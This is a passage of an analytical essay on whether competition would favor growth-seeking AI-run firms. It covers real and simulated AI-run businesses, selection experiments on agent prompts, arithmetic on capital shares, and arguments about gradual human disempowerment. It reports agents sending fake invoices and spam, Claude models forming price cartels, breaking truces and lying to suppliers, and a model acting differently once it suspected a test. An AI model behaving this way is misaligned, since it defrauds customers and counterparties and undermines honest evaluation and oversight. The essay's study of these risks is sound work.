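The AI developer Anthropic separates votes from ownership even further in its October 2026 filing to go public. Fortune reported that month in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* that a trust elects most of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. The seven co-founders hold, through a company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing that vote. If the founder in the example gave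 away 80% of their shares and kept control, the personal cost of the expansion would fall from $90,000 to $18,000. The recipients would bear the other $72,000, which a founder who cared about them would still take into account.

Protection from takeover does not make a company seek growth. The protected managers whom Bertrand and Mullainathan studied built less, and protection could as easily let Anthropic's leaders slow down when investors want faster expansion. Whichever course they choose, a low share price will not bring in a buyer to reverse it. The founders' control ends if fewer than three of them remain in their holding company for 90 days, but the trust will still choose most of the board unless someone amends its powers.

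## What AI-run businesses and simulated markets have shown

An *AI-run firm* is a business in which AI systems make the main operating decisions, whoever owns it. Several now sell to real customers, and researchers have tested many more in simulations. These firms could help show whether competition favors those that seek growth, but only if their goals differ and success in the market determines which goals spread. In most cases so far, an owner or researcher gave every firm the same goal.

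### A target of doubled revenue

Skyfall AI, a San Francisco startup, has bought three small online businesses and put a network of AI agents called Steve-001 in charge of them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reported the company's first results in November. Monthly revenue rose 127.7% at one business and was still 3% below its level at the time of purchase at another. The third business was too new to judge.

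In July, Skyfall planned to spend up to $1 million on a business and double its revenue within six months. According to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026), the AI would control pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations, and people would keep only legal duties such as filing taxes. But by the November launch, a human owner set the direction and approved the most important decisions.

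Doubling revenue is a growth target that a firm can meet at a loss, so revenue figures alone don't show whether profit rose. Suppose the most successful business started with sales of $10,000 a month and pays 40 cents to supply each dollar of sales. A 127.7% rise in sales increases what is left after supply costs from $6,000 to $13,662 a month. If the extra advertising and computing cost more than the additional $7,662, profit fell.

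Skyfall's earlier research gave reason to doubt that AI would run a business well. In Mini Amusement Parks, a theme park management simulator it published in late 2025, people did several times better than the leading language models. Models have improved since then, so the gap may have changed.

### Andon Labs' vending machine, shop and café

Andon Labs, which builds and tests AI agents, installed an AI-run vending machine at Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. After a year, co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026), "I don't actually think humans can do much better."

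Anthropic thinks the business may have become profitable in spite of its chief executive, an agent called Seymour. At first, Claudius, the agent running the business, gave discounts indiscriminately and gave away too many items. The researchers then added Seymour, whose goals for the business came with the exhortation "Build the empire." Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and Seymour approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. The exhortation alone doesn't show that Seymour ran the business for growth.

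Andon Labs has also opened a shop, Andon Market, and a café in Stockholm. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports that the company gave an agent called Mona a lease, a budget and full authority over the café's operations. The café was busy in its first two weeks, but that doesn't show that it covers its rent and wages. At the shop, Andon Labs employs the staff and guarantees their pay. It told Blooloop that the project was "not for economic opportunity" and not meant to grow into a chain. An owner with those aims can keep a shop open whether or not it makes a profit.

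### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

In a test that began on November 30, 2026, three AI models each started five businesses on Pion, Andon Labs' platform for autonomous companies. Under the rules described in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business had $1,000, a bank account, a website and no human help. It could not send unsolicited messages and had to deliver its product within 24 hours. The goal was profit, but all 15 businesses lost money. The averages below come from Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

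| Model | Sales by its five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Astra, the model that came first, sold nothing. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) that Astra had calculated that doing nothing would be most profitable. Andon Labs attributed this conclusion more to pessimism than to data.

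The model that lost the least money was the one without customers, while Claude took in the most from sales, $698, so Andon Labs would have funded different models depending on whether it rewarded low losses or sales. Adding that revenue to Claude's losses implies that its businesses spent about $1,711, or $156 per sale, while the average sale brought in $63. Later profits might make up for these early losses, but 77 hours is too short to find out. The test also ended before selection could eliminate any business, since even the worst one still had about half its money.

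### Told to grow, or told to make money

In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an agent ran a simple iPhone app for 24 hours with the instruction "Grow this business as much as possible, now." The agent made several useful changes to the software, then spent most of the day looking for ways to reach customers. The number of users rose from 61 to 66, but the app earned no new revenue, and the company put the total loss at $447.

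Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) repeated the experiment with a different goal, telling seven models to "make as much money as possible." Each had $300 and 72 hours. They also earned nothing. One sent strangers invoices for work it had not done, part of $12,431 in fake invoices. Another collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. Almost all the agents chose to stay idle most of the time.

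This is the closest we have to a comparison of a growth-seeking AI-run firm with a profit-seeking one, but it can't show which goal works better. The first agent also lied and sent spam, and neither agent earned any revenue. The models, budgets and businesses differed too. Until agents can reliably find customers, their competence will affect their results far more than whether they seek growth or profit.

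### Competing vending machines

Agents do much better in Vending-Bench, a simulation that Andon Labs uses to compare models. In the current version, *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and deals with complaints. Under its instructions, only its bank balance at the end of the year counts. An agent is eliminated if it cannot pay the machine's $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row.

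By late September 2026, the highest score Andon Labs had published was GPT-6 Astra's $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) adds results for three newer models, alone and in the Arena, where they run competing machines at the same location.

| Model | Average final balance alone | Average final balance in the Arena |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
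| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

Competition lowered the balances by 12% to 27%, and some models tried to avoid it. Claude Opus 5, the predecessor of Opus 5.5, proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games, but TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it broke 11 truces. It also paid customers $8.54 in refunds across the six games, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, but it lied to suppliers. In one email, it lowered the prices it had paid by about 21% and presented the results as its previous supplier's prices.

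Claude Fable 5 came closest to expansion when it planned to make a competitor a dependent wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. In the reasoning quoted in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, the model described this as "an opportunity to profit." Control over the competitor was a way to reach the goal Andon Labs had set, so it isn't evidence that the model valued size for its own sake.

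The simulation could hardly reveal such a preference. Each agent has a single machine, and profits after the year ends do not count, so investing for the future becomes pointless as the deadline approaches. Agents may also behave differently because they know about the test. When Claude Fable 5.2 finished 12th in November, it recalled details from the paper that introduced Vending-Bench and suspected that customers' complaints were test questions, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It placed only small orders and missed wholesale discounts.

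### Selection among copied instructions

None of these tests let successful agents reproduce. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation that did. Each run had 20 agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent answered the same arithmetic problem, which involved multiplying five-digit numbers.

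Agents started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer. One market fined them 500 for a wrong answer. The other had no fine for mistakes but charged one unit for each *token*, a word or piece of a word, the agent wrote. An agent went bankrupt when its balance fell below zero. To replace it, the program picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude rewrite that survivor's prompt "with variation." The researchers never told the agents how the market paid them, and the agents had no memory of earlier rounds, so they could not adapt on purpose.

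To check whether rewriting alone pushes prompts in some direction, Pilgrim and colleagues ran a neutral version without money. Each round, two agents chosen at random disappeared, and any agent's prompt could replace them. They ran each version ten times. The table shows averages for the first and last rounds, with earnings calculated from the payment rules.

| Version | Correct answers | Tokens per answer | Earnings per answer | Final agents descended from the leading founder |
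|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for mistakes | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | −215 → +70 | 47% |
| Charge for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | −209 → −60 | 93% |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | none | 32% |

In the market with fines, the later prompts included instructions to work step by step and double-check. In the market that charged for tokens, they included instructions to be "a silent calculator." Mistakes cost nothing in the token market, but accuracy collapsed because agents that wrote less also got more answers wrong. Holm and colleagues had found the same kind of side effect in their simulated markets.

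Selection did not cause all of the change. Accuracy also rose by 29 percentage points in the neutral version, about half as much as in the market with fines. The neutral version's rise was not statistically significant, but Pilgrim and colleagues accept that rewriting may have favored longer, more careful prompts. They could attribute the final accuracy in both markets and the fall in tokens to selection, but not the rise in tokens in the market with fines.

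The earnings column supports Alchian's version of the selection argument better than Friedman's. Selection raised profit in both markets, but agents in the market that charged for tokens were still losing an average of 60 units per answer when the experiment ended. They had done better than their predecessors without maximizing profit.

The experiment's design did not allow agents to grow as firms do. An agent with 2,000 units answered one problem per round, just like an agent with 100. It could not buy capacity, cut its price or take a rival's customers, and its savings only protected it from bankruptcy. Successful prompts were copied into new agents, but each new agent started with the same 1,000 units. The experiment therefore shows that selection can change how AI agents behave when successful prompts are copied, which addresses the old complaint that Alchian's firms had nothing resembling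 heredity. It does not test whether a firm that reinvests more would beat one that earns more.

### Overproduction or collusion?

Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, had language models, including GPT-4, compete directly by choosing how much their firms would produce and how much to invest in lowering costs. The models received past prices and profits but not the formulas used to calculate them. The study compared their choices with the outcome in which each firm makes its most profitable choice given what the others choose. In the earlier quantity duopoly, that outcome was 4 units each.

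Models playing against each other produced less than the benchmark and kept prices high, in some cases at least double the benchmark price. Medium and large firms consistently produced less, while small firms sometimes produced more. Profits were generally higher than at the benchmark. This behavior is the opposite of growth-seeking and resembles the restraint that people learned in the 1,200-round experiment.

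The models chose output well and invested close to optimally when their opponents were programmed to choose their most profitable output, so a lack of skill alone does not explain their other results. When the researchers made the few largest firms follow such a program, prices fell to the benchmark. But investment in this market could not make a firm permanently larger, because the benefit disappeared after one period. Each firm could also invest no more than 20% of its initial profit.

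In *Market-Bench*, Zheng, Duan and colleagues (2026) had 20 AI models bid against one another for limited stock, then set prices and write slogans to attract customers. Money from one round paid for bids in the next, so early success helped a firm expand. Over six rounds, the four largest sellers' share rose from 23% to 33%, and most of the other models became nearly inactive. Profit margins shrank as competition intensified.

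OpenAI's o3 behaved most like a growth-seeking firm. It met the largest share of customer demand, 42%, but kept only 9.7% of its revenue as profit, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 19%. The two models had about the same revenue, judging by each one's profit divided by its margin, so o3 earned about half as much profit. Zheng and colleagues suggest that it bid aggressively and gave up margin for volume. It is impossible to tell from its accounts whether it did so by mistake or by preference. The goal was also less explicit than in Vending-Bench, because the researchers scored the models on profit, but in the prompts they published they asked only for valid bids, prices and a slogan.

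### Who chose the goals

Both simulated markets used models that are now well behind the best available, so the tendency to collude may not carry over to newer models. Andon Labs found opposite behavior in two successive versions of Claude Opus. If a disposition changes with each release, it depends more on how the developer trains its models than on which firms survived in a market.

The real businesses depend on people even more directly. Skyfall's founders set the goal of doubling revenue, and its backers, who include Fidelity, pay for the attempt. Andon Labs chose profit as the goal of its tests and decided how long each would last. Y Combinator's *Light Anchor* describes a startup that uses AI agents to run one main brand and several experimental stores, and its vision is "thousands of consumer businesses." That plan for rapid expansion comes from the founders. Selection for growth could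 begin with investors, if they give more money to the companies whose revenue rises fastest and don't ask what the growth cost.

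## Whether expansionist AI-run firms would be selected for or against

Nobody has yet run a market in which AI-run firms reinvest their earnings in growth and pass on their goals, so predictions rest on models and argument. These predictions depend mostly on how much the firms pay out and who owns them.

### What an AI manager changes

Suppose the costs of the original firm in the running example include $80,000 for its manager, and an AI system could do the job equally well for $10,000 of computing. Profit rises from $120,000 to $190,000. If the firm still reinvests 40% of its profit, capital grows by 7.6% a year instead of 4.8%. If the owner leaves the whole $70,000 saving in the firm on top of the original reinvestment, growth reaches 11.8%, but if the owner takes it all out, growth stays at 4.8%. Replacing the manager helps the firm expand only if the owner leaves some of the savings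 in it, and only until rivals replace their managers too and prices fall.

Copying strengthens selection, whether it favors expansionist firms or works against them, because an owner can install the same AI model with the same instructions in a second firm, or leave the model and instructions unchanged for decades. However, owners may not want to keep the old policy, and developers now replace their models often. Copying can also weaken selection by removing variety. If every firm runs the same model with the same instructions, the firms will differ little in ways that selection could act on, and a single mistake could harm them all.

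Copying AI managers might also remove a limit on company size. *If all invested dollars are managed by agents, will competition consolidate*, a 2026 forum post, argues that companies run by people become sloppy as they grow, while an AI manager can copy itself whenever it has too much to do, so the company that compounds fastest would absorb the others. A 2025 paper, *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, suggests that investors may get the best returns by pooling their capital under a few very powerful decision-makers, human or AI. Other limits on growth would remain, because a company with all the managers it needs can still run out of good projects or push down the price of what it sells.

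Visible objectives could help or hurt a growth-seeking firm. If rivals can inspect an AI manager's instructions and see that it will keep producing, they may cut their own output, as in models of strategic delegation. But investors can read the same instructions and refuse to fund the firm. Both effects depend on the instructions revealing what the system will do and on the owner being unable to change them secretly. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that an AI system's goals also come from its training and accumulated memories, which nobody fully observes.

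An AI manager may also reinvest faster. A firm that earns 12% a year and reinvests once a year grows by 12%. If it earns 1% a month and reinvests every month, it grows by 12.7%. The difference is much larger at high returns. A firm that would double in a year if it reinvested yearly would grow by about 161% if it reinvested monthly. But to benefit, the firm must have good projects waiting and be able to build quickly. If its equipment takes a year to install, faster decisions could lead it to order too much.

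### One percent of the capital and no payouts

Suppose people hold 99% of all capital and consume 2% of their wealth each period. AI-run firms hold the other 1% and pay nothing out. Assume for now that nobody has a claim on these firms and that all capital earns the same return, r. After n periods, the firms' capital divided by people's capital is:

(1/99) × [(1 + r) / (0.98 × (1 + r))]ⁿ = (1/99) × (1/0.98)ⁿ

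The return cancels out of the ratio, which reaches one when n = ln 99 / ln(1/0.98), or after about 227 periods. At that point the firms hold half of all capital. This is the equal-returns case in Blume and Easley's comparison of patience and return, where only saving matters. If a period is a year, the firms take about 227 years to reach half, however fast the economy grows.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

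| Change to the example | When AI-run firms hold half of all capital |
|---|---|
| None | After 227 periods |
| People consume 1% of their wealth | After 457 periods |
| The firms earn 6% and people earn 5% | After 155 periods |
| The firms pay a yearly tax of 1% of their capital, and the government spends it | After 453 periods |
| The same tax, but the government gives the money to people who save it | Never, though their share approaches half |
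| The firms pay a tax of 2% of their capital | Never, because their share stays at 1% or falls |
| People who consume nothing start with 1% of all capital | Never, though the firms' share approaches half |
| People consume a fixed amount, 2% of their initial wealth, and all capital earns 5% | Never, because the firms' share stays below 2% |

The last row matters most if AI makes the economy grow very fast. Someone whose wealth doubles every year may not want their consumption to grow as fast. If consumption falls far enough behind wealth, people can live much better than before and still keep nearly all the capital.

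If people own the AI-run firms, they own all the capital throughout. But suppose that each period they consume 2% of their total wealth, including their shares, while the firms still pay out nothing. All of this consumption must come from capital outside the firms, so the firms control half of all capital after 194 periods and about 98% after 227. Shareholders can sell shares to one another, but this adds no capital outside the firms, so they will soon need payouts from the firms to keep consuming at this rate.

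### Wasting some of the return

The example assumes that AI-run firms invest as well as everyone else, but they could earn lower returns and still gain share. If people earn 5% a period and then consume 2% of their wealth, their capital grows by 2.9%. An AI-run firm that reinvests everything needs a return of only 2.9% to keep up. At 4%, it would gain share despite earning a percentage point less than people do, although its share of total capital would take about 430 periods to grow from 1% to half.

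A firm that expands at a loss, losing 5% of its capital a year, will have lost half of it in less than 14 years. Only increasing returns or willing investors could keep it going. Even among firms that reinvest everything, if one earns 4% per period and another earns 5%, the first firm's size relative to the second would halve in about 72 periods. If owners can copy the better firm's decision rules exactly, the wasteful policy could disappear sooner.

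Selection may thus favor AI-run firms that expand without favoring those that expand badly, and the likely winner is again the patient profit maximizer.

### Earlier warnings about selection

Dan Hendrycks argues more broadly in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that the conditions for natural selection apply to AI systems and that selection often favors selfish traits. He and his colleagues restated the argument in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). By selfish, they mean traits that expand AI's influence at people's expense, whatever the system intends. A system that helps engineers build more capable but less understandable successors would count.

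The argument is a reason to expect useful systems to spread even if they weaken human control, but it doesn't show that growth-seeking firms will win. Customers and owners do much of the selecting, and they can reward a system for low prices or high payouts. Which systems spread depends on what customers and owners reward and what they can observe.

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) describes a market closer to the one in question. In the story, companies adopt software that automates management, and those that don't fall behind. Mostly automated companies begin trading with one another and form a "production web" that no longer needs human workers. Each company roughly maximizes production in its industry. At first, people get cheap goods, while boards lose track of what their companies are doing. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need to survive.

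Critch argues that competitive pressure can produce this result no matter which company or system takes each step, so fixing a single company would not prevent it. But pressure to automate is not the same as pressure to produce without limit. Shareholders have good reason to object to a company that uses their money to make more and more goods and never pays them, so the scenario requires that they lose control before they act.

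Selection against a company that looks after its owners could also be very weak. Suppose two AI-run companies start at the same size and earn the same return, but one pays its owners 0.1% of its capital each period and the other pays nothing. The first would take nearly 700 periods to become half the size of the second. If people's share of the capital is large enough, even this payout could support them. Competition would be a much greater danger if serving people slowed a company's decisions or lowered its return by several percentage points.

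### Would people still own the capital?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies serve people largely because they need people's labor and spending. Wages make up about 60% of US national income, and consumer spending about 70% of the economy. If AI replaces workers, most people stop earning wages and have less influence as customers. Companies that insist on close human oversight would lose to companies that let AI make decisions faster.

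Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may become richer while AI systems direct a growing part of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to afford land, energy or food because AI-run activities outbid them. The ownership example describes relative disempowerment. It would lead to absolute disempowerment only if AI-run firms competed with people for the same scarce resources and bid up their prices faster than people's wealth grew.

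Tom Davidson replied in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, that people could lose their wages without losing their capital. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the people who own capital. If they do, owners can keep creating more AI systems, and competition among them may drive their wages down to the cost of computing. Davidson also saw no reason why competition would require AI systems to own anything. A person can compete by telling an AI system to make as much money as possible, without oversight, and keep the profit.

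This answers the claim that firms must give AI ownership in order to survive. It doesn't answer the concern about control, because an owner who never checks on a firm may not notice that it has stopped working for them. Davidson accepts that the outcome could be extreme inequality among people. He guesses that disempowerment of everyone is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI, if developers can make AI do what they want.

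He also sketches the best case he can for the opposite view. AI systems that use some resources for their own projects might give their users an advantage over other people. Each user would gain share from other users, while people as a whole lost share to AI. Over time, people might adopt beliefs that justified the arrangement. In a firm, the owner would let the AI manager keep part of the profit because the firm would still grow faster than its rivals.

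In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren (2024) gives another reason why owning capital at the start may not be enough. Landowning aristocracies entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and much of the political power, yet industrialists overtook them. Land was no longer the best investment, and owners could not easily buy into every new business. Beren argues that even if only 1% of value goes to newcomers in each round, the original owners' share shrinks geometrically.

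How fast the owners' share of capital shrinks depends on whether they lose 1% of their capital or 1% of their income each round. If they lose 1% of their capital, their share halves after 69 rounds. If they lose 1% of their income, and everyone earns and reinvests 5%, it takes about 1,455. What the owners lose also has to go to AI systems that can keep it. Beren accepts that companies have little economic incentive to build independent systems, since obedient ones are more useful, but thinks they may gradually give AI more autonomy.

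### What the economic models assume

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) models an economy in which AI can do every essential kind of mental work but production also needs physical capital, including computer chips and robots. In this model, physical capital becomes the scarce input because AI software is easy to copy. The share of income going to owners of physical capital approaches 100%, and even the share paid for AI software approaches zero.

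Growiec and colleagues also describe a "dual" economy in which AI systems control their own income and both people and AI accumulate machines. People's share of the capital gradually vanishes, even if AI respects their property. But the human side of this economy still relies on human mental work, which grows slowly. If people could invest in the AI-run side and receive its return, slow growth on the human side would not by itself reduce their share. Growiec and colleagues deliberately leave preferences and market structure open, so their framework does not predict how much either side would save.

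*Capital in the 22nd Century*, a related essay by Trammell and Patel, considers selection among people. It argues that heavy saving used to lower its own returns, because adding machines made workers scarcer and raised wages. Full automation would largely remove this effect. People who persistently saved more than others would then pull further ahead, until nearly everything belonged to the biggest savers and those who invested for the highest long-run return. An expansionist AI-run firm that gained share by reinvesting more than others would therefore have human rivals who do the same.

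The assumption that everyone will earn the same return is also doubtful. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes the view that they will, because everyone will have about equally good AI investment advisers. Trammell and Patel reply in effect that advice is of little use to people who cannot buy the investment. Many of the fastest-growing firms are private, and private firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

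*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticizes accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. The ownership example doesn't require such progress, because the return cancels out, but it does assume that tax rules, property rights and saving habits stay the same for two centuries.

### A company that AI runs and people own

Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or *A-corp*, a legal form for firms owned by people and run by AI systems. An A-corp could hold property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. Its AI manager would hold a digital key that proves its authority, and could give other AI systems limited permissions, such as the right to spend up to $100.

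The main purpose of an A-corp is to identify which AI system is responsible when something goes wrong. Copies of a model can appear and vanish within minutes, which makes it hard to hold any one of them accountable. A court could take money from an A-corp, and its managers would want to avoid this because they need money and computing power to pursue their goals.

Arbel and colleagues expect selection among A-corps. If a manager gives broad powers to a system with different goals, the manager and the system may each rush to spend the company's money before the other does. The company then runs out of cash, can no longer buy computing power and "dies." Companies whose AI systems work toward compatible goals and guard their resources would survive.

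This process selects for coherence and solvency, and a coherent A-corp could run one warehouse for a century without trying to grow. Growth-seeking could still spread, since money and computing power help with almost any goal, but Arbel and colleagues offer no model or data to show that the largest A-corps would win. They also suggest that owners might reward successful AI managers by letting them use some of the company's assets for their own purposes. That would bring back a form of the spending by managers on themselves that AI was supposed to eliminate, and the company would grow more slowly.

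### What could stop the expansion

Arbel and colleagues note that a sole owner who dislikes how an AI manager uses the money could take out all the assets as dividends and close the company. Shareholders in a large public company usually lack that power, so an AI manager there could retain earnings for much longer. Growiec and colleagues discuss *universal basic capital*, which gives everyone a share of capital income that they cannot sell to pay for consumption. But a share in a company that never pays out gives them nothing to spend.

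Replacing an AI manager should be easier than replacing a founder, who may hold a majority of the votes. A new owner could also change the instructions throughout a company at once, which would make takeovers a stronger restraint. But owners must first notice the problem. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to work at a scale and speed that people can't oversee, and Beren points out that managers already know much more about a company than its investors do. In an A-corp, whoever holds the master key can spend the company's assets, so owners would also need a reliable way to revoke that key.

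Bankruptcy removes firms that run out of money, but it can encourage reckless expansion before that. Suppose an AI-run company with $100,000 of its owner's money can expand in a way that is equally likely to gain $300,000 or lose $500,000. The expansion loses $100,000 on average, but if the owner is not liable for the company's debts, the owner gains $100,000 on average while lenders and others with claims on the company lose $200,000. Half of the companies that try this fail and the other half quadruple their capital, so the policy looks successful if only the survivors are counted.

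Courts can make owners pay when they have given a company too little money to cover its likely debts, and lenders can charge higher interest or refuse to lend. But bankruptcy closes a company without erasing its decision rules, and someone else can copy them into a new one. Arbel and colleagues expect the costs of registering and funding each new A-corp to discourage this.

Under competition law, regulators can block a merger, but a firm that grows by charging low prices is harder to challenge. In Critch's story, this kind of growth doesn't count as harm under the law because customers keep getting cheap goods. Since a 1993 US Supreme Court decision in a dispute between cigarette makers, anyone who accuses a firm of predatory pricing must show that its prices were below cost and that it was likely to recover its losses later. An accuser could fail to prove the second condition against a firm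 that wanted size for its own sake and never planned to raise its prices. Arbel and colleagues suggest limiting growth more directly by requiring an A-corp to have a record of trustworthy behavior before it could grow beyond a certain size.

Taxes could offset full reinvestment. Davidson suggests that governments could take more than half of AI's income. In the ownership example, if the government spends the money, a 42% tax on the AI-run firms' profits would be enough to keep their share constant at a 5% return, and a 22% tax at a 10% return. But Growiec and colleagues warn that owners can move capital abroad unless countries cooperate. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) adds that a government that relies on taxes from AI, as some do on oil, has less reason to care what its citizens want. It therefore argues for introducing taxes on AI use before governments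 come to depend on them.

The ownership example assumes firms on which nobody has a claim, and whether such firms can exist depends on the limits of legal personhood. Delaware, where many US companies are incorporated, requires a corporation's directors to be human. Other legal forms are more flexible. Wyoming and Tennessee recognize organizations that make decisions through software, and Arbel and colleagues cite legal scholars who argue that software could control an ordinary company through private agreements. Arbel and colleagues themselves propose requiring every A-corp to have identifiable human owners.

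*Consider granting AIs freedom* discusses the opposite approach, in which AI systems could own themselves and sign contracts. An AI system with those rights could accumulate capital without owing anyone a payout. But banning ownership by AIs would not prevent endless reinvestment. A firm whose human owner told its AI manager never to pay anything out would gain share just as quickly as a firm that owned itself.
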